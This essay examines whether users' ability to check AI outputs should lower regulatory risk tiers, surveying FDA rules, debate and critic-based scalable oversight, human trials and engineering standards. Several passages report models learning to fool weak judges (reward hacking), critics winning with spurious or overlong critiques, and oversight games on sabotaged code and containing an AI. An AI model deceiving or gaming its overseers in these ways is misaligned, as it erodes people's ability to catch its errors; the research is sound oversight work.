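Similar worries have arisen in mathematics, even though it has excellent proof checkers. Fields Medalist Akshay Venkatesh said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI could make mathematicians lose their direct experience of mathematical understanding. The proof checker Lean would still reject invalid proofs, but someone who understands the mathematics has to judge whether a formal statement expresses the right idea.

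### What a verifiability axis can rank

A rule based on verifiability works best for errors that the user would suffer or have to answer for, and that the user can catch before anyone acts. Other harms need separate tests. A clinician who reviews non-urgent advice about a patient fits the rule fairly well, because although the patient bears most of the harm, the clinician is professionally responsible for the decision and has time to reconsider it. This is a point in favour of the US exemption.

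| Source of harm | Effect of the user's check | What a regulator would need to test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Helps only if the user also questions the specification | Whether the specification matches the intended purpose |
| Misuse | None, or makes the harm more likely | How much the system could help an attacker, and who can use it |
| Harm to other people | Depends on the user's incentives | Error rates and outcomes for the people affected |
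| Action before review | Too late for irreversible actions | Which actions the system can take alone, and whether people can undo them |
| Shared errors | Helps if users report what they find | Incidents across all users |
| Loss of skill | Weakens over time | Users' detection rates, at regular intervals |

Supporters of verifiability can fairly reply that no single axis is meant to cover every risk, so the remaining harms are a reason to add other axes. Severity doesn't measure misuse either, but that isn't a reason for regulators to ignore it. The FDA's grid already combines severity with autonomy, and the US exemption for clinical software excludes the highest-risk class of device.

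The reply is convincing for a rule in which verifiability adjusts a system's rank, but less so for one in which a human check removes most of the other duties. In California, for example, a qualifying review by a recruiter removes duties such as giving applicants advance notice. Those duties protect applicants, who can't check the output themselves, so the recruiter's ability to check it is a poor reason to drop them.

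A system's tier also depends on how the regulator combines the axes. A system that writes exploits might rank 1 out of 5 for undetected errors, because its output is easy to test, and 5 out of 5 for misuse. Averaging the ranks would put it in the middle tier. If the regulator used the highest rank instead, the system would stay in the top tier however easily users could check its output.

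## Can AI help people check work they could not check alone?

A person can check an answer by working it out again and comparing the results, but this is of little use when the person is much worse at the task than the AI system. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

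The cases were simulations. The physicians were generalists, as KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports, and they worked alone, so a team of specialists might come closer to the system's score. Even so, the gap is too wide for a physician to check the system reliably by solving the cases again. If a physician did this for 100 of the hard cases, and the physician and the system made mistakes independently, the physician would be right in about 6 of the 17 cases that the system got wrong, but wrong in about 53 of the 83 that it got right. A disagreement is therefore weak evidence against the system. If the physician always preferred their own answer, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%.

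In the diagnostic example, a doctor who accepts every answer will be right 83% of the time. A doctor who checks the answers can probably do better, because recognising a diagnosis may be easier than thinking of it, and a further test may confirm it. Scalable oversight tries to extend that advantage to work that people can't judge unaided. Its methods give the person a smaller question to decide, usually with help from another AI system. A method would be worth using in the diagnostic example only if it raised the doctor's accuracy above 83%.

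### Splitting the task into parts

Task decomposition breaks a question into smaller ones until a person can check each answer. Suppose the pharmacist with the 200-claim report on blood thinners wants to know whether the newer drug is safer. An AI system could split this into questions about which trials exist, what each measured and found, and how much weight each deserves. If a part is still too hard to check, the system splits it again. The pharmacist checks the smallest parts and then checks that together they support the conclusion.

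The method assumes that the parts are easier to check than the whole, and that a correct set of parts guarantees a correct conclusion. The first assumption is reasonable for claims about what a single trial found, but doubtful for the claim that the search found every relevant trial, which isn't much easier to check on its own. Decomposition also doesn't reduce the number of claims, so the pharmacist needs assistants to check most of them. Researchers have proposed training these assistants in stages, with each generation helping people to supervise the next, but an early assistant's mistakes can then carry over into later ones.

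### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in an output, and the person decides whether each fault is real. If the critic flags the report's dose for one trial as wrong, the pharmacist can check it against the trial in a minute or so. The method relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. It also needs a critic that finds most of the real faults and flags few false ones.

Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that AI critiques could help people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues showed the same for AI-written code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that both kinds of critic could also invent problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticise. Whether critics remain useful as AI improves depends on which effect is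 larger.

False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs contain an error, and a critic flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. It raises 132 flags, and 36 are real. Investigating only the flagged outputs is far less work than checking all 1,000, so the critic is worth having. If a better model makes only 10 errors, the same critic raises 108 flags, and 9 are real. The person checking them now finds nothing wrong 11 times out of 12, and may reasonably begin to ignore the critic.

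False alarms of this kind are common in software. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions, such as asking for an explanation and a proposed fix, can make this worse. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck in AI bug-finding, because when developers use more computing power to search for bugs, they get more false reports as well as more true ones. It proposes requiring a proof of concept for each report, a short program that triggers the bug. AI agents sometimes produce proofs of concept that don't work, but running them can expose this. A critic of a medical recommendation can rarely offer such conclusive evidence.

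Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. They used AI models in every role, with programming problems and visual logic puzzles that had known answers as the tasks. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge gets input only from the model that proposed the solution.

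The critic improved the judge's score by 7–16 percentage points in three of five model pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7–10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected roughly as many correct ones as before. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

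Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often when it had the critic's opinion to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But the second condition plausibly applies to people too, because a busy doctor could easily treat a critique as a second opinion and skip the check it was supposed to prompt.

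A critic may still be useful even if it cannot judge the whole answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weaker model helped train a stronger one, as long as they weren't misleading. The stronger model could use a good hint even though the weaker model could not have supplied the full solution. This is encouraging for training, where the stronger model works out the rest of the solution, but less so for a doctor, who has to decide whether a particular hint is misleading.

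### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and try to expose each other's mistakes. A person decides which system won, and developers can train the systems by rewarding the winner. If one system argues that a patient has a rare infection and the other that she has an autoimmune disease, the dispute might narrow to whether a certain antibody test was positive. A physician can look up that result even if they could not judge the whole diagnosis alone. The method rests on the assumptions that a convincing lie is harder to tell than to refute, and that the person will judge the last point in dispute fairly.

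The theoretical argument uses ideas from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can confirm the answer to an NP problem by checking a short piece of evidence. Other claims have no short evidence. For example, to prove that White can force a win from some position in a board game, someone would have to show a winning move for White after every possible reply by Black, which could take more pages than anyone could read.

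A debate replaces all those pages with one game. The debater who claims that White can win plays White, the opponent chooses the strongest replies, and the judge only has to see who wins. If both play perfectly, White wins that game exactly when the claim is true. Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters could use this method to help a judge who has limited time answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe this class is much larger than NP.

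Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a debater could break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even knowing that there is one. If one step of a 100-step argument is wrong, an opponent who can't tell which and challenges a step at random has a 1% chance of picking it.

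In prover-estimator debate, one system, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each, without having to identify which one is false. If the conclusion requires ten independent subclaims to be true and the estimator gives each of them 93%, the conclusion has a probability of about 48% (0.93^10). The prover must then choose a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

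The method is useful only for stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to establish a true conclusion, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one. For a safety check, failing to establish a true conclusion is better than accepting a false one. The guarantees are mathematical, however, and don't show that a tired clinician will judge the final subclaim correctly.

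Early experiments had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year, Kenton and colleagues reported smaller and less consistent gains when weak AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics and coding problems. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting useful evidence, not from better checking. Debate seems to add least when the judge already has access to the evidence, as a rule like Criterion 4 expects of the clinician.

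### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also train the system itself to write answers that are easier to check, rather than adding a helper afterward as the methods above do. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues did this with a game between a strong model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. They rewarded the prover in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in another role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle. Over time, the solutions the prover wrote in the first role became easier to follow.

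The method assumes that people can follow what a small model can follow. They only have to read the solution, as they would anyway. But a solution can be easy to follow and still be wrong, and Elasky and colleagues point out that the game rewards clear reasoning more than true conclusions.

Training on human approval carries the same risk, but without a verifier that learns from attempts to fool it. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that such training could make wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. If a developer trained a medical model on doctors' ratings, the doctors might catch fewer of its errors afterwards, even though the explanations looked better. Training would then have lowered the detection rate (d) in the formula for residual risk.

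In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model judging its solutions. The judge decided the reward without knowing the correct answers, as a person would have to without an answer key. When the model worked alone, its rewards kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the same model also played a critic who earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

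Adding a critic raised the model's peak accuracy modestly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. The peak was 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the answer key. The main benefit of the critic was that accuracy didn't decline after the peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every exchange because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful explanations. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the trained model became more accurate while its critic learned to win with spurious critiques. Human judges have weaknesses too, so a developer who rewards a critic for persuading doctors should expect the critic to exploit some of them.

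### What happens when people use the help

Most of these experiments used AI models as judges because models are cheap and quick. Fewer experiments have used people, and three of the larger ones had less encouraging results.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a single adviser. For people who stayed wrong, the adviser also raised confidence about twice as much as the debate did.

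*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 507 people on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most of the public, such as mirror life. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the final difference of nine points could also be due to chance.

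In such experiments, researchers make the advisers argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A commercial product would usually argue for the answer it considers right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied that more realistic case in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and told them that the chatbot they could consult was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the chatbot answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

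| Study | Unaided accuracy | With one AI adviser | With AI arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, mainstream views | 63–64% | 55.9% | 71.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 69% | 73% |

The participants in the last study did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI by itself. They were right 71% of the time, and accepting the AI's direct answers would have given them 75%. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, sometimes because it changed its answer during the conversation. But their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that it had got right. Their checking therefore lowered accuracy overall, but it would count as an improvement in residual risk, which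 includes only the AI errors that people fail to catch.

In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that reading both arguments helped people when the AI was wrong, but there was no clear overall benefit. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a hopeful 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They found that, on the general-knowledge questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Some of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy is sensible, but it works only as long as people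 know things the model doesn't, and it gives them no way to judge an answer outside their knowledge.

A larger survey by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments in 2024, fits this explanation. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, so AI help seems to work best for users who have less need of it.

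In the Carro experiment too, people would have been right much more often if they had simply asked one of the models instead of reading a debate. The five commercial models that served as judges chose the correct statement 85–93% of the time before seeing any debate, when the researchers hadn't given them a false belief. People who read a debate chose it 57.6% of the time. Asking a model works only if the model is honest, and debate is meant for cases in which nobody can assume that. Debate is therefore worth studying, but 57.6% is still far below a level of accuracy that could justify lighter regulation.

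Combining several people's judgements looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. An individual's confidence was also a sign of accuracy. Of the people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but this confident group made up only 28% of the sample. A hospital with enough reviewers could let the confident ones decide and refer the other cases to somebody else.

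### How help declines as the gap grows

An aid that works for a slightly stronger system may fail for a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games in which a weaker AI model oversees a stronger one that is trying to defeat it. They described the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected chance of winning of

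1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

so a gap of 400 points leaves the weaker player about a 9% chance. Each model received a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game. An overseer can then do better or worse than its general rating suggests, depending on whether the game favours oversight.

Oversight succeeded most often in debate. When the AI system being overseen was 400 points stronger in general capability than its overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 13.5% in a game of finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% in finding sabotaged code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt to contain an AI system. All four rates fell as the gap widened. On most sets of questions, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

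These figures already include a strategy for narrowing the gap, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one until the chain reaches the strongest. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 85% of the time give about a 52% chance of success overall.

The percentages depend heavily on the games and on an imperfect measure of general ability, so they shouldn't be applied directly to doctors and diagnostic software. The direction of the result matters more than the exact percentages. A model used as an overseer can be upgraded, but a clinician's ability stays much the same when a vendor releases a new version of a diagnostic system. If the vendor upgrades only that system, an assistant that was good enough to help clinicians check the old version may not be good enough for the new one.

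### When an AI checker adds little

A second AI system is most useful as a checker when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a diagnostic system makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and a checker catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. If the two systems err independently, 8 errors remain. If the checker has the same flaw that caused half of the errors, it catches none of those 20 and 16 of the other 20, so 24 remain. Its real detection rate is then 40%, although a test on unrelated errors would have measured 80%.

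*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Many of the experiments on debate and critics used copies of one model on both sides. A copy assigned to look for faults may find careless slips, but it can't easily correct a false belief that both copies share.

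AI judges can also be biased towards their own work. Elasky and colleagues note that Zheng and colleagues identified this self-enhancement bias in 2023 in language models used as judges. If a checker runs on the same model as the diagnostic system, the bias could lead it to advise the doctor to accept the system's answer even when the doctor is right to reject it.

Using different models should reduce the overlap. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate before giving final answers. When the judges were models from several companies and had different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In those uniform panels, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority did,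 so agreement among copies was a poor sign of truth. But models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so a hospital that buys a second model shouldn't assume that its judgments are independent of the first model's.

### What assisted checking means for risk tiers

Rules such as Criterion 4 assume that users can check an output alone, while oversight research starts from cases where they can't. Both can be right about their own cases, since a doctor hardly needs a debate to compare a patient with a guideline passage. But Criterion 4 doesn't account for how much better the software is than its user. The FDA assumes a clinician with enough time and training, but the physicians in the Microsoft study, who had training and reference materials, were right in only 36% of the hard cases.

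A developer could reply that a system that is 83% accurate doesn't need approval from someone who is 36% accurate. This argument has some force, because overruling such a system on a hunch will often hurt the patient. But it would justify a lighter tier by the system's accuracy, not by the doctor's ability to check it. Somebody would have to establish that accuracy, and the exemption removes the FDA review that might do so.

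The developer could instead add an AI assistant and argue that users can now check the output. Suppose that users miss 28 of 40 errors when working alone and 12 with the assistant. If a regulator lowers the product's risk tier because of this improvement, the product's safety depends on the assistant. When the assistant is switched off, or a new version works less well, users will again miss 28 errors, and they could miss more if they have stopped checking for themselves. The assistant is then a safety component, like an alarm on a ventilator, and needs its own evidence that it works.

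A regulator seeking that evidence could make a good start with the two conditions from the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, asking whether the assistant is better than the intended users at recognising the system's errors and whether the users check what the assistant tells them. The first can be tested without users, as long as the test includes errors that the diagnostic system really makes, but testing the second requires people.

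When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court may decide for the other side by default, with no opponent to point out flaws in the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested whether an AI assistant helps people review such cases. Participants each reviewed 12 cases, and only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. Everyone had up to ten minutes per case, and any requirement they hadn't decided by then counted as satisfied. The comparison shows the assistant's effect under that time limit, but court staff usually spend about four minutes per case, so a court would still need to know whether the assistant helps people working that quickly.

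Users can check an AI assistant's findings without needing another checker if the assistant gives them something they can confirm themselves, such as a program that triggers a bug or the sentence in a patient's record that contradicts a recommendation. Such findings are useful even if the assistant is often wrong, because the user can discard false alarms. An assistant that only reports that an answer is probably correct gives the user another output to trust. A regulator could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence that the second kind of assistant is reliable, especially if it runs on the same model as the system it checks.

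## How could a regulator measure whether users can check an output?

Engineers in several industries already score the chance that somebody will catch a fault before it does harm. Car designers do so under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. They rate each hazard in three ways:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive);
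- exposure, from E1 to E4, which is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous;
- controllability, from C1 to C3, which is how well the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

As a guide, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. The three ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous design and testing, while hazards that rank below A need only ordinary quality control.

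When severity and exposure are at their highest, a C3 hazard needs integrity level D, a C2 hazard level C and a C1 hazard level B. Human control can lower the requirement by two levels, but a frequent and potentially fatal hazard still needs level B even if 99% of drivers can control it. Only hazards that practically anyone can control (C0) need no integrity level.

The rating depends heavily on what engineers assume about the driver. Suppose a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane cuts out without warning. The hazard is rated level B if the driver is watching the road and can steer at once, but level D if the driver has stopped watching. Engineers often have to choose between these assumptions before they have a finished car to test.

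Testing whether drivers can control a fault takes a lot of people. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can do it, a carmaker would need 29 drivers to try and all of them to succeed. To show this for 99%, it would need 299.

### Why the car industry stopped multiplying scores

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to deal with first. Engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often its cause arises) and detection. A detection score of 1 means existing controls will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means they almost certainly won't.

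Engineers traditionally multiplied the three scores. A failure with a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 8 had a product of 216. If better inspection lowered the detection score to 2, the product fell to 54, even though the failure was just as severe and frequent.

The main criticism is that the product gives all three scores equal weight (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). A failure that threatens lives but is easy to detect (10 × 6 × 2) has the same product, 120, as one that customers hardly notice and nobody detects (2 × 6 × 10). The scores are also only rankings, so a detection score of 8 isn't four times as bad as a score of 2, and multiplying the three scores has no clear meaning.

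In 2019, the American and German car industry associations published a handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores with a table called Action Priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. A high priority means engineers must improve the design or controls, or justify in writing why the current ones are enough. A low priority requires no action.

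| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Old product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 | High |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 | Medium |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 | Low |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 | High |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 108 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |

Detection still matters a good deal for severe failures that are fairly rare. Once such a failure's occurrence score reaches 6, better detection makes no difference, and engineers have to prevent the failure instead.

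The handbook also limits the credit for human checking. According to Quality Digest (2020), inspection by a person can't earn a detection score better than 6 in the analysis of a manufacturing process. In the table above, a human inspector could therefore lower the first failure's priority from high to medium, but not to low. Only a technical control, such as a drill that won't start unless the part is in the right position, could reduce the priority to low.

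The formula for residual risk multiplies rates, so the objection to multiplying rankings doesn't apply if a regulator measures c and d. The objection about severity still applies, because a regulator who looked only at the product could let a good human check offset a deadly error that happens often.

### Why information for users ranks last

ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, ranks the ways to control a risk. According to the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the best is to design the hazard out. The next best is to add protection, such as an alarm or a lock that prevents a dangerous action. The weakest is to give users information, including warnings, instructions and training, because people have to remember it or look it up, and what they learn in training fades.

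Much of what the FDA recommends for Criterion 4 is information of this kind, such as labelling that describes the software's method, data and validation results. By contrast, software that withheld a drug suggestion until the doctor entered the patient's kidney function would have a built-in protective measure.

If a device maker's tests show that users have difficulty with a critical task, the FDA won't accept a new label or more training as the solution unless the maker provides data showing that the change reduces the risk enough. Makers of exempt clinical software don't have to submit such data. The FDA revised its human factors guidance in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports no fundamental change in what the agency expects of these tests.

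### Cars that relied on attentive drivers

Some cars can steer and control their own speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. This arrangement resembles Criterion 4 because it is safe only if a person catches the system's failures.

In 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a system of this kind. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part, and concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that in 211 crashes, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic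 steering.

The 211 crashes look more like failures to check (a low c) than failures to detect (a low d), since most drivers who look at a stopped vehicle will recognise it. The 111 may involve a different problem, because a driver who doesn't know the system is off won't know there is anything to correct.

The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in March 2026 that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes of Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system. CNN (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered around the stopped vehicles ahead. The cars' systems for detecting distraction missed glances away from the road. Ford replied, according to ArcaMax, that investigators found no defects in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor. That reply is fair about the equipment, but drivers do sometimes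 drink or look at their phones, so a safety rule that depends on their attention has to allow for it.

Investigators count crashes, not the occasions when a driver took over in time, so these figures don't give a detection rate. They also don't show whether supervised automation is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but they do show that a driver's duty to pay attention is poor evidence that the driver will. Monitoring helps only partly, because a camera can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road but not that the driver has noticed the hazard. Similarly, a log of how often doctors open the sources behind a recommendation is some evidence about c but almost none about d.

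### What a good seeded-error test looks like

A seeded-error test is the most direct way to measure checking, because the share of planted errors that users catch is c × d, the rate at which they examine outputs times the rate at which they detect errors in the outputs they examine. If the software also records which outputs users examined, the tester can estimate the two rates separately.

The result is only useful if the test resembles normal use. A maker that wants to show that hospital doctors can check its software's antibiotic recommendations could easily choose test conditions in which the doctors do better than they would on a ward.

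| Feature of the test | Realistic choice | Choice that inflates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The doctors who will use the software | Specialists, or the maker's own staff |
| Time | The three minutes a ward doctor has | No limit |
| Outputs | The usual length and number of sources | Short outputs that rest on one source |
| Errors | Ones the software has made, including omissions | Obvious invented mistakes |
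| Frequency of errors | About as rare as in practice | An error in every second output |

The last row matters because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). The tester should also count how many correct recommendations the doctors reject, since a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error.

The FDA already expects several of these features when device makers test whether people can use a product safely. Participants must represent the intended users and should generally not be the maker's own employees. Professionals and patients count as separate groups, with at least 15 people in each. If users would get training, some time should pass between the training and the test, so the results reflect what people remember.

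Testing fifteen people may be enough to reveal that a screen is confusing, but not to measure well how often users catch errors. If users catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%, provided the errors are spread over many users. A cautious regulator would use the bottom of the range as its estimate.

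A usability study can then help explain why users missed the errors, which a seeded-error test alone would not show. In the FDA's version, participants use the product without help or interruption, and the tester interviews them afterwards. The interviews might reveal that doctors opened the right guideline but read the passage for children, a mistake the maker could address by linking to the exact paragraph.

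### Measuring after release

Test results can go out of date, so a regulator would also need evidence from ordinary use. Lenz notes that the FDA's ideas for AI devices include periodically repeating standard tests, watching for declining performance, and having clinicians review a sample of outputs.

A sampled audit can measure how often the software is wrong, but it is an inefficient way to measure how often doctors catch its errors. If 4% of recommendations contain an error, experts who re-examine 500 of them will find about 20 errors. They would then have to find out what the doctor did in each case, and 20 cases are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

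Even basic follow-up after release is uncommon. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices. The documents for only 62 (9%) included a prospective study after release.

Airports get around the shortage of real errors by using software to add fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, the software reveals the test and records the result, so managers can estimate detection rates during real shifts, with real queues and tired staff. Screeners know that these tests happen but not which bags are tests.

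A hospital could copy most of this. The antibiotic software would occasionally show a wrong recommendation, wait for the doctor's decision, and reveal the error before any order reached the pharmacy. The main difficulty is that, unlike an airport's fictional weapon, a wrong recommendation could harm a patient if the software failed to reveal it in time. Planted errors would also take up doctors' time and might make them distrust good recommendations. A safer version would add past patients' cases to the doctors' workload, clearly separate from any system that can issue orders, but the doctors would then know they were being tested.

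### An illustrative rule

A regulator could use these measurements to adjust scrutiny without letting them override severity. In the rule below, which uses invented figures, severity sets a product's minimum tier, and the tier sets how many test cases every maker must submit before sale. Each product also starts with an extra requirement, which the maker can reduce by showing that users catch errors.

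| Worst plausible harm | Minimum tier | Test cases always required | Extra test cases at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Serious | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Fatal | 3 | 1,200 | 800 |

required cases = minimum + extra × (1 − c × d)

A wrong antibiotic can kill, so the antibiotic software is in tier 3, where the requirement starts at 2,000 cases. Suppose 200 hospital doctors each review 25 recommendations, with an average of one planted error per doctor, and catch 120 of the 200 errors, or 60%. The regulator uses the bottom of the plausible range for the catch rate, 53%, so the maker has to submit 1,200 + 800 × 0.47 = 1,576 cases. Even if the doctors had caught every error, the maker would have to submit 1,200.

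The reduction applies only to what the maker tested. If the maker sells the software to patients, or extends its output from one guideline passage to a report with 200 claims, the requirement returns to 2,000 cases until a new test supports a reduction. The same happens when the maker changes the model, because the new version may make errors that are harder to notice.

The regulator would have to define which changes to a system should invalidate its test result, such as a new language model, and which shouldn't, such as a new font. Lenz points out that generative AI may change continuously, or perform differently over time without any distinct modification. Setting an expiry date for each result, perhaps a year after the test, would partly address this problem.

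The minimum is there because checking doesn't make an uncaught error less severe and does little to prevent harms such as misuse. It also protects patients if doctors check less carefully in practice than they did in the test.

A rule based on measurements of how well users check outputs would fit software that the FDA already regulates as a device. It wouldn't fit the exemption for clinical decision support software, which depends on the maker's intent and involves no review before sale that the agency could adjust. Congress would probably have to change the law before the FDA could use such measurements to decide which software qualifies for the exemption.

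### The case for authorising specific uses

Konrad and colleagues propose a broader test. They argue against what they call the open-box fallacy, the demand that developers explain a model's internal workings before anyone may use it for important decisions. They point out that society licenses surgeons without a theory of how their brains work, but examines and monitors them, holds them liable and withdraws their licences when necessary.

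Understanding a model's internals doesn't guarantee better outputs either. Konrad and colleagues cite research in one clinical setting that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in the model's internal activity and how well its outputs reflected them.

They would authorise each specific use of a model, not the model in general, because its abilities vary between similar tasks. In an experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. Each use would have to satisfy six conditions:

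1. Most real use falls within the authorised purpose.
2. Somebody or something can check the outputs.
3. The organisation monitors performance after release.
4. A named party is responsible.
5. People affected can get reasons and appeal.
6. The organisation has set out in advance when it will restrict or withdraw the system.

Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the lowest score decides the result, so one missing condition blocks authorisation. Antibiotic software whose users caught 90% of its errors would still fail if nobody monitored it after release. The illustrative rule above would allow fewer test cases for the same software, which is a weakness of that rule. Conditions on responsibility and appeals also protect people such as job applicants.

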